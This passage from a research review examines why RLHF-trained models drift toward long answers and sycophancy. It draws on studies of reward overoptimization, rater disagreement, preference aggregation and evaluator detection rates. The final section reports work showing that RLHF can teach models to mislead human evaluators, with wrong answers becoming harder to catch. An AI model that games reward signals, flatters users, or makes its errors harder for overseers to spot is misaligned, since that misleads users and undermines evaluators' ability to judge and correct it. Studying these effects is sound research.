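| Average tokens before and after standard PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

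The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. The judges were language models simulating human preferences, and Singhal and colleagues note that such judges may themselves favour long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the team also sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. Those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent of the time, while the model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent, so training for length must have changed something besides length. The team guesses that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model learned to write longer answers by describing things in more detail.

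The problem seems to have started in the reward models. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Balancing the training pairs so that longer answers no longer won more often reduced its accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, where guessing would give 50, so the model had learned little besides length. Tripling the KL penalty shortened WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, which fits the pressure claim, but it hardly changed answer length on the other two datasets.

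Of the evidence for the pressure claim, the 2 percent figure is the hardest to reconcile with the detection-bias view, because the team could calculate it without naming or measuring any attribute other than length. At a given length, PPO's other effects on WebGPT answers, known or unknown, added almost nothing to reward. An unnoticed attribute is therefore unlikely to have been a bigger source of reward than length.

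Failures could still be hidden in two ways. An attribute that increases with length, such as the number of unsupported claims, would count as part of the length effect. Reward is also a poor guide to harm, since a small shift in reward might come with a serious loss of accuracy. Unlike in WebGPT, more than half of the reward gain in Stack was unrelated to length, although Stack answers began close to the maximum length and had little room to grow. These results are good evidence about why length topped the early reports, but they are weaker evidence about current systems because they are old, come from small models, and developers have since adopted corrections for length.

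A longer answer isn't necessarily worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that reward rises with length when the added tokens carry real information, and that in an uncorrected reward model the relationship flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. Pressure towards longer answers should weaken where the relationship flattens.

### When pressure makes a model more agreeable

The evidence on agreement is more mixed. Under the covariance rule, the effect of training depends on whether agreeing answers tend to score higher. Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it. They scored all 128 with public reward models and called the difference between the two averages the reward tilt. The endorsements scored higher on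 average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

The researchers then applied optimization pressure using best-of-N. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and less common on the others. The researchers had measured the tilt on answers from a different model, so this result tested a real prediction. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic overall than its SFT counterpart.

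On most of these prompts, greater optimization pressure should make the model more willing to correct the user. Whether it increases or decreases agreement overall depends on the size of the reward gaps and on how the original model behaves. This may be why preference training had such uneven effects on sycophancy in the stage-by-stage tests of open models.

The effect of optimization pressure can even reverse on a single prompt. Shapira and colleagues give a theoretical example in which rare, very high-scoring answers dominate once the pressure is strong enough. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a model's answers agree with the user's mistake and score 1. The other half correct it, but nine in ten of these corrections are clumsy and score 0, while one in ten is excellent and scores 3. Agreement has the higher average score, 1 against 0.3. Best-of-N picks an agreeing answer when the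 batch contains at least one and no excellent correction, which has probability 0.95ᴺ − 0.45ᴺ. That is 50 percent with one answer, 77 percent with four, 44 percent with sixteen and 4 percent with sixty-four. A researcher who tested this model at best-of-4 would therefore report that pressure increases sycophancy, while one who tested it at best-of-64 would report that pressure nearly eliminates it.

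Optimization pressure also needs an existing bias to amplify. Shapira and colleagues trace this bias to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, and show that its direction depends on the average log-odds of preferring agreement. Knowing how often raters choose agreement isn't enough to determine it. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine-tenths of these pairs and only 1 percent of the time in the rest, where the agreement is outrageous. They choose agreement 54 percent of the time overall. But the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model ends up slightly favouring correction, because the few strong preferences against agreement outweigh the many mild ones for it.

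The pressure claim explains how a slight preference turns into a strong habit, but not why the preference data favoured length or agreement in the first place, which depends partly on who did the rating. The two attributes are also not entirely separate. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which a model optimized to exploit either length or sycophancy also did more of the other. If that is typical, asking which comes first may not mean much.

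### How many comparisons a reward model needs

The claim about data volume starts from the same gold-standard experiments, in which Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially. Larger reward models did not need much less data to pass the threshold, although the team says this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be a quirk of the setup.

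If each domain had its own threshold, one with 500 comparisons would have a reward model that was nearly guessing. Gao and colleagues did not find a neat formula for the effect of data, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. Ignoring constants, the best achievable gain in true reward grows like

√min(ln M, K)

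where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, meaning the KL divergence that training may use up.

In this argument, training is a search for the best answer in a large random collection, where true quality follows a bell curve. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, and the best of 2M random draws lies at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. The divergence budget K also limits the gain, to √(2K) standard deviations, because a model that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the few best answers. The lower of the two limits applies, and a suitable choice of comparisons provably comes within a constant factor of it.

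In a domain with 100,000 comparisons and a budget of K = 8, the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons is 11.5. K is smaller, so it limits the gain to √8, or 2.83, and ten times as many comparisons would not change that. In a domain with 200 comparisons and the same budget, the logarithm is 5.3, so the amount of data limits the gain to √5.3, or 2.30. More optimization pressure can't raise this gain. The last 2.7 units of the budget add nothing to it, and the model risks being overoptimized.

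A training run normally has one KL penalty for all its prompts, and developers tune it for the run as a whole. A penalty that allows a suitable amount of optimization in domains with plenty of data may allow too much in domains with little.

But the same calculation suggests that the effect is small. The second domain has one five-hundredth of the data and still gets 81 percent of the gain, because logarithms grow slowly. The formula describes the best achievable result and doesn't predict how much quality falls once training goes too far. Estimating that drop requires something like the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, and nobody seems to have fitted them separately for domains with little data and domains with a lot.

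To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0 percent for ln M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M itself. The difference between √(ln M) and ln M was statistically significant only for the larger proxies. The fit stayed at about 95 percent or better when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. Because a smooth curve fits this well from 600 comparisons upwards, a threshold at 2,000 is unlikely, and the earlier threshold may have been specific to the older models.

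The team always used 300 comparisons per prompt and increased M by adding prompts, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. Because the number of comparisons and the range of subjects grew together, the results can't separate their effects. The results also don't yet extend to human preferences or to full policy training.

Which answers people compared also matters. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace overoptimization to the language model's shift during training away from the SFT answers that people compared. A reward model that can't represent human preferences perfectly will learn the best fit for those answers, which generally differs from the best fit for the new ones. Even unlimited comparisons of SFT answers may not remove this error.

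Their remedy is to retrain the reward model partway through, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current model is likely to write. A comparison gets nine times the weight if the current model is three times as likely as the SFT model to write each of the two answers. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks without new labels. Collecting new labels should help too. Gao and colleagues calculate from their reinforcement learning curve that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with new comparisons for each round, adds βd ln k to the gold score, provided the coefficients stay the same. The number of comparisons in a domain is therefore an incomplete measure of how well the reward model scores answers in that domain.

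### What public preference datasets contain

Companies seldom publish their preference data, but several open datasets exist. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts in four general open datasets into twelve task categories. Requests for information were the largest category in all four, at 51 percent of HelpSteer, 49 percent of UltraFeedback, 38 percent of TuluDPO and 37 percent of ORPO. Mathematics made up 29 percent of ORPO and 17 percent of TuluDPO. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2 to 6 percent.

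Those categories describe the task, and a contested question can fall into almost any of them. Asking whether rent control works and asking for the boiling point of ethanol both count as seeking information. The breakdown therefore can't show how thinly these datasets cover contested questions.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes SynPref-40M, a collection assembled from more than 40 public sources, and estimates from a language model's labels that 73.8 percent of the pairs have low controversiality. So contested material may well be in the minority, but if the remaining quarter of some 40 million pairs were all about contested questions, that would still be more than ten million comparisons, a substantial amount of data. The paper takes low controversiality as a sign of a clear preference between the two answers, so the rating may have little to do with whether people disagree about the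 subject.

A higher share of mathematics in a dataset does not always lead to better mathematics scores. ORPO has a higher share than TuluDPO, but when Djuhera and colleagues trained the same Llama model on each dataset, TuluDPO gave the better score on a hard mathematics benchmark (22.7 against 20.4), while ORPO did better on simpler word problems (82.0 against 79.5). The researchers suggest that the number of examples and their quality may matter more than the share.

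Their results also include a rough test of the data claim. A fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only coding problems, so it has no comparisons from any other domain. The team used it to run DPO on two models that had already had the same supervised fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 57.9 → 70.7 | 72.7 → 84.5 |
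| Hard mathematics (MATH) | 12.1 → 15.1 | 36.2 → 36.3 |
| School science (ARC-C) | 55.0 → 45.1 | 59.2 → 59.6 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 60.4 → 53.4 | 60.9 → 61.2 |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande) | 76.4 → 69.9 | 73.2 → 70.5 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 46.8 → 56.2 | 51.6 → 52.1 |

Coding improved in both models, as expected. In Llama, three of the uncovered domains got considerably worse, which fits the data claim, but TruthfulQA improved by more than nine points with no comparisons of its own. In Qwen, most of the uncovered domains barely moved. None of these domains had any comparisons, so the number of comparisons can't explain why some scores fell and others rose, or why Llama declined much more than Qwen. The test is indirect, because these benchmarks mostly test ability and DPO has no separate reward model. Even so, it suggests that a lack of data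 makes a domain vulnerable but doesn't determine how its score will change.

### From one reward to many domains

Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both track a single overall reward. Giving each domain its own curve and M means assuming that a reward model learns the domains more or less separately.

A reward model probably learns about a contested question from comparisons on other subjects too, because it starts out as a language model and uses one network for everything. Aouad and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the number of comparisons by a factor p, which represents how much the relevant answers to different prompts overlap. Suppose a contested question has 200 comparisons of its own, and 1% of the 100,000 comparisons on other subjects are also relevant to it. The other subjects then contribute the equivalent of 1,000 comparisons, five times as many as the question's own. Aouad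 and colleagues describe p as a stylized quantity, and nobody has measured it for contested questions.

A reward model also gains some of its knowledge before preference training. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests how well reward models distinguish several dimensions of preference. On the easier version of the test, a Llama chat model that had not been trained as a reward model scored 75.2 percent, and one trained on large-scale preference data scored 79.6. The added data accounted for only 4.4 points, although the chat model may have already learned from preference data during its own development. The paper also finds that no reward model does well on every dimension, and offers two possible reasons. Preference data may concentrate on some dimensions and neglect others, which would fit the data claim, or current training methods may be bad at balancing them. The results don't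 distinguish between these explanations.

A direct test would train a reward model on one domain and try it on others. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses this design with reward models trained on a weaker model's labels, and allows no examples from the target domain at any stage. It points out that a good score on held-out comparisons from the same source shows only that the model has learned that source's preferences. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well, however much data they were trained on. If that held within each domain, developers could check a domain's validation loss without considering how many comparisons were used for training. On contested questions, though, a low loss would show only that the reward model predicts its raters well.

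If the data claim is right and contested questions have few comparisons, they should be among the first things to degrade. But none of the six recurring degradations in the reported ordering is specifically a failure on contested questions. Tülu 3's increased agreement with users on philosophy questions after DPO may fit the prediction, but nobody has reported how many philosophy comparisons its training data contained.

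Either the prediction is wrong, or the failures occur but are missing from the literature. The prediction could be wrong because contested questions have plenty of data, or because the reward model learns enough about them from other subjects. If the failures do occur, data volume explains why they happen but not why they go unreported. Something like detection bias has to explain the missing reports. The data claim is therefore a poor alternative to the detection-bias view on contested questions, since it fits the record only if detection bias is also present. The pressure claim is a better alternative because, at least for length, it explains a prominent report by a large effect and needs no assumption about what researchers missed.

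Separating the two claims would require varying pressure and data independently within the same domains. Even then, a shortage of comparisons is only one reason a reward model might do badly on contested questions. Aouad and colleagues' noisy labels were random errors around a single true ranking, and more data averages such errors out. When raters disagree because they want different things from an answer, more comparisons will measure the disagreement more precisely but won't resolve it.

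## The view that the choice of raters sets the order

When raters want different things from an answer, the reward model's scores depend on who the raters are. The reported ordering of failures may therefore come from the rater pool, meaning the people who supply the preference data, and their expertise, background and working conditions. On this view, training amplifies what the raters reward and fails to correct what they overlook. Length and agreement would then lead the list because the raters of the past few years liked long, agreeable answers, and the list would have been different with other raters.

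This view holds only if differences between raters change how a trained model behaves. Many studies show that raters differ, but far fewer show this effect.

### Expertise and time

Raters can reward only the qualities they recognize. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement among raters, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn that majority voting is risky on complex tasks, where laypeople may outnumber experts. For example, two laypeople who prefer the clearer but wrong answer about a drug interaction would outvote a pharmacist who prefers the correct one. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the highest-quality judgments can improve them further.

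Using specialist raters does not fully solve the problem. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), legal annotators compared outputs of known quality and preferred the better one only 66.9 percent of the time. The study's main result, a difference between scoring with a rubric and choosing between two outputs, held across levels of experience. MultiPref, a dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), would allow a more direct test. It contains four judgments per comparison, supplied by 227 crowdworkers of differing expertise. Researchers could train a separate reward model on the judgments from each level of expertise and see which failures follow, but *ResponseRank* uses the data to learn how strong each preference is.

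Raters' lack of time may matter as much as their lack of knowledge. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) timed its raters and found that they generally spent longer on an answer's epistemological quality, roughly its soundness as a source of knowledge, than on its presentation, so a hurried rater can save the most time by skimping on soundness. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots, suggests that some users may not read both answers and may judge by length, tone or formatting. It lists this as a possible bias but does not measure it.

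Fast raters are not necessarily careless, though. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people judged 60 pairs of stories, with median times ranging from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. One notably fast judge was a professional reader, and excluding that person's judgments changed the overall win rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points. None of these studies trained one model on hurried judgments and another on slow ones, so the effect of rating time on a finished model is still unknown.

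### Demographic and national background

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of raters' backgrounds by training models on feedback from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a participant-recruitment site. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. An uncensored model had written the answers, so the raters saw many offensive ones.

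Men had 18 percent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27 percent higher odds than liberals of giving a higher emotional awareness rating, and Black participants had 44 percent higher odds than White participants. Ratings did not differ significantly between participants living in Germany and those living in the United States on any of the five scales.

The team then used DPO to fine-tune seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with feedback from liberals than from conservatives, and 0.046 higher with feedback from White raters than from Black raters. Toxicity was 0.035 lower with feedback from women than from men. Feedback on one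 quality had no significant effect on the other.

The choice of raters changes a model, but by modest amounts. The gap between women's and men's feedback is about a seventh of the 0.242 drop in toxicity that came from training on everyone's ratings. The scorer adds uncertainty because two human experts checked it on only 50 responses. They agreed with it 85 percent of the time on average, but the check is too small to show whether its mistakes favour one group's idea of toxicity.

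The experiments address only one of the six recurring degradations, the loss of benchmark skills. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 2.8 points higher after liberal feedback than after conservative feedback, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1.6 points lower. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so both gaps could be noise. The team reported nothing on length, sycophancy, diversity or calibration.

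Ali and colleagues also chose a subject on which raters' background should matter a great deal. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic traits often shape judgments on socially charged tasks, such as identifying toxic language, but do not consistently explain disagreement on tasks such as rating sentiment or word similarity. A preference for longer answers seems closer to the second kind. If so, demographics are unlikely to explain why length came first.

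### Combining judgments that disagree

In Ali and colleagues' data, different raters gave the same answer different scores in about 85 percent of cases. Developers have to turn these conflicting scores into a training signal, and the rule they choose can matter even when the raters stay the same.

When a pool of raters prefers answer A to answer B by 60 to 40, the reward gap is 0.405. At β = 0.1, a model that starts with equal odds ends up giving A about 98 percent of the time. With a stronger KL penalty, β = 1, the same model would match the raters' 60:40 split.

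The result also depends on the original model. If that model gave A only 10 percent of the time, training at β = 0.1 raises this to 87 percent, but training at β = 1 raises it only to 14 percent, far from what the raters wanted. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses how the KL penalty carries the starting model's bias into the result, and shows that in certain cases the minority's answer disappears altogether, which it calls preference collapse.

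This arithmetic is the best theoretical argument for the rater view. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another prefer A, a pool drawn two-thirds from the first group splits 60:40 for A, and a pool drawn one-third from it splits 40:60. At β = 0.1 and with equal starting odds, a model trained on the first pool's preferences gives A 98 percent of the time, and one trained on the second pool's gives it 2 percent of the time. Replacing a third of the raters therefore reverses the model's behaviour. However, this requires a fairly even split. If nine in ten members of every group shared a preference, no change of pool would reverse it.

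Developers can also make a split among raters more lopsided before training begins. The table's figures apply when three raters, drawn independently from the 60:40 pool, judge each pair and the model starts out equally likely to give either response.

| Rule | Pairs kept | Split in the training data | Reward gap | Model gives A, β = 0.5 | Model gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 100% | 60:40 | 0.405 | 69% | 98.3% |
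| Majority vote | 100% | 65:35 | 0.610 | 77% | 99.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 28% | 77:23 | 1.216 | 92% | over 99.9% |

Ali and colleagues compared five rules in practice, measuring how far each reduced toxicity relative to the model without fine-tuning.

| Rule | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating per answer | −0.146 |
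| Unanimous answers only | −0.039 |

Requiring unanimity sharpens the signal most in the calculation but had the smallest effect in the experiment, probably because it discards most of the data. The rate of disagreement implies that only about 240 to 275 of the 1,761 rated answers had unanimous ratings. Keeping every rating also gave the model about three times as many labels as majority voting did. The amount of data can't explain all the differences, because averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one label per answer, as majority voting does. Averaging probably helped by preserving some information about how strongly raters felt, which a majority vote discards.

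The difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's feedback. On this measure, how the developer handled the ratings mattered more than the raters' sex.

### Whether the ratings record preferences

All of this assumes that raters have preferences to combine. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that many recorded judgments are not such preferences. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Some respondents answered without having an opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude. Other people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. People may also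 read a word such as "helpful" differently, one as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and a rater who always reads it the same way will pass any test of consistency.

To look for unstable judgments, the team searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for cases where someone had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures, such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. Because they picked these cases for their inconsistency, the figures describe only inconsistent ratings, not preference data in general.

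*PluriHarms*, which presents a dataset of harm ratings, examined three pairs of prompts that differed only in wording. The same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases. Two other studies suggest similar rates of inconsistency. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that raters contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged 75 comparisons a second time, they chose the same side in 68 percent. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it only slightly better.

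When some raters' judgments are unstable, a 60:40 split in favor of A can come from very different pools. Every rater may have a firm view, or 20 percent may firmly prefer A while the other 80 percent choose at random. The reward gap is 0.405 in both cases, and at β = 0.1 a model trained on either pool gives A 98 percent of the time. That result goes against the firm preferences of two-fifths of the raters in the first pool and none in the second.

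Undecided raters distort the comparisons more if they lean towards something superficial. Suppose 40 percent of raters have real preferences that divide evenly between the longer and the shorter answer, while the other 60 percent have no view and pick the longer one two times in three. The longer answer then wins 60 percent of the comparisons (0.2 + 0.4), and training teaches the model to write longer answers. Nobody has shown that length bias arose this way, but it would explain how an attribute that few raters care about could dominate the reward.

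Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. The scale may explain part of this difference, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

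The inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which counts against the objection that these raters were simply not paying attention. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by choosing a pool of people with different traits.

### Sycophancy in the preference data

The rater view implies that some pools of raters reward sycophancy more than others, which can be checked. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three datasets. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had made the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public site. Community Alignment has annotators in five countries and is meant to capture diverse values.

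A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of three human labelers on 92 percent of 299 test items. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
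|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with bad moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it. Agreeing with a valid claim is good behaviour, so a large part of the overall preference for agreement is harmless in itself. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could still learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

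Some of the contrast comes from the answers annotators were shown. The two answers were equally agreeable in 70 percent of Community Alignment's comparisons, against 40 percent in HH-RLHF, so Community Alignment's annotators had fewer chances to show a preference for agreement. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment. If two answers differed only in agreement and a model was equally likely to give either before training, training at β = 0.1 would make it give the agreeable one about 97 percent of the time with HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, and 73 percent with Community Alignment. These percentages only illustrate how much a seven-point difference between pools could matter, because real answers differ in many other ways and the researchers audited the labels without training a model on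 them.

The datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, and the researchers attribute the contrast partly to what each set of annotators was asked to do. They isolated the effect of instructions in a second experiment with an AI judge. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one grading rubric that promoted it and one that promoted its opposite. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained to promote the opposites and 37.9 percent under a neutral rubric. For 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. Instructions can therefore make a model more sycophantic while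 the judge stays the same, but the effect was small even with values chosen to produce it.

### When the raters are also the evaluators

Developers often use similar people to supply preferences and to test the finished model. This makes the rater view hard to distinguish from detection bias, because raters who overlook a flaw, such as a factual error in a fluent answer, will reward it in training and miss it in evaluation.

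Let s be the chance that a rater notices a certain flaw. The rater compares a polished answer that contains the flaw with a plain answer that doesn't, and chooses the polished one unless they notice the flaw. The flawed answer therefore wins a fraction 1 − s of the comparisons. If β = 1 and the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, the trained model gives the flawed one with probability 1 − s. If raters from the same pool then evaluate the model, they will flag a fraction s(1 − s) of its answers.

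If raters notice a flaw 80 percent of the time, the model is wrong in 20 percent of its answers, and evaluators flag 16 percent of all answers. If raters notice a flaw 20 percent of the time, the model is wrong in 80 percent of its answers, and evaluators still flag 16 percent, even though this flaw is four times as common. In the reporting formula, a low s both raises incidence and lowers detection probability, so the two explanations reinforce each other.

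Both explanations predict that more careful evaluators would find the hidden flaws, as OpenAI's researchers did in 2019 when they read their summarizer's output and disagreed with their own labelers. The explanations differ on what happens if the developer then retrains the model on the careful evaluators' preferences. On the rater view, the flaws should become rarer, whereas if detection bias is the whole story, they should stay as common as before and only be reported more often.

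### Failures that many pools share

Length is the hardest failure to explain by the choice of raters. In Singhal and colleagues' PPO experiments, answers grew longer whether the preferences came from human labels, upvotes on a technical forum or synthetic labels. Training on the preferences of OpenAI's labelers had already produced longer summaries in 2020. These sources of preference have little in common, yet outputs grew longer with all of them, though by different amounts.

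*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people on an academic forum tended to prefer concise, informal comments, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, favoured longer and more formal ones. A model trained on that forum's votes might well become terser. Replacing the people with an AI judge would bring back the familiar problem of excess length.

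AI judges may have learned their preference for length from earlier human raters, as a defender of the view could argue, but this would weaken the claim that the choice of raters sets the order. If most pools of raters, and the judges trained on their ratings, share a preference, choosing different raters will seldom remove it.

Reduced diversity depends even less on who the raters are. The choice of raters determines which answer the model favors, but the optimization causes the narrowing, which also occurs when an automatic checker supplies the reward instead of raters.

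## Which failures evaluators miss

The detection-bias view depends on evaluators noticing some kinds of failure much more often than others. Researchers can measure this only with confirmed failures, because otherwise they can't count the ones evaluators miss. To get confirmed failures, some teams have checked answers more carefully than their evaluators could, and one has planted the failures itself.

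### What crowdworkers mark and what they overlook

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in 900 texts and a separate group give the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by four language models of the time. The first group answered ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it refused a reasonable request, repeated itself, stated something false (a factual error) or misrepresented material in the prompt (an inconsistency).

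The team then used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less, so a model could make more of both with only a small drop in its preference scores. Four error types had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1 percent of the texts, too few to support a conclusion.

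A small score penalty for false statements can mean that the scorers didn't notice them, or that they noticed and didn't mind. The regression can't separate the two. It also probably underestimates how much factual errors lower scores, because it relies on the crowdworkers' marks to identify the texts that contain them. If the crowdworkers missed some false statements, texts with errors were counted as error-free, which shrinks the measured difference in scores.

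Agreement between evaluators is less direct evidence than it appears, because the statistic Hosking and colleagues used, Gwet's AC1, tends to be high for rare errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, people who judged the same texts scored 0.94 on refusals and 0.64 on factual errors. Hosking and colleagues attribute the gap to effort, since anyone can see a refusal but checking a fact takes work. However, refusals made up 3.5 percent of ordinary answers in their next experiment, and two people who each flagged a random 3.5 percent of texts would score about 0.93.

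The next experiment is more informative because it compares crowdworkers with a more careful check. The team collected 1,500 texts from five models, which had been instructed to write in an authoritative or a cautious tone, or in complex or simple language. The crowdworkers couldn't see these instructions. They marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did, and this gap was larger for assertive text and smaller for cautious text. Tone did not significantly affect how the crowdworkers marked irrelevance, bad formatting or self-contradiction.

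The crowdworkers mistakenly reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in normally worded ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers noticed that the cautious texts tended to be shorter, and so made fewer claims that could be false.

Detection therefore differs by kind of error, and for factual errors it also depends on how the text sounds. The size of the difference is harder to measure. Suppose 20 percent of texts contain a false statement and crowdworkers flag 15 percent. They may have caught three-quarters of the false texts and raised no false alarms, or they may have caught only 35 percent and wrongly flagged a tenth of the accurate texts. The gap between the two rates gives only the minimum number of misses. The researchers also knew their hypothesis when they did the careful check, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

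Tone matters because preference optimization may change it. Overall scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. At any given quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. The models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The models are also too old for their error rates to be a good guide to current systems. The effect of a confident tone may still hold, since it depends mainly on readers.

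### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

If training makes answers sound better without making them more accurate, evaluators should catch a smaller share of the wrong ones afterwards. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured that share on two tasks with known answers, before and after training.

One task came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired through a freelancing site, had three minutes to read the passage and decide which answer was right. The other task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct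 decisions, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

For QuALITY, the team ran RLHF twice, with one reward model trained on human judgments of this kind of answer and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written about 2.4 simple tests per program. The APPS reward approximates human approval without using preference data.

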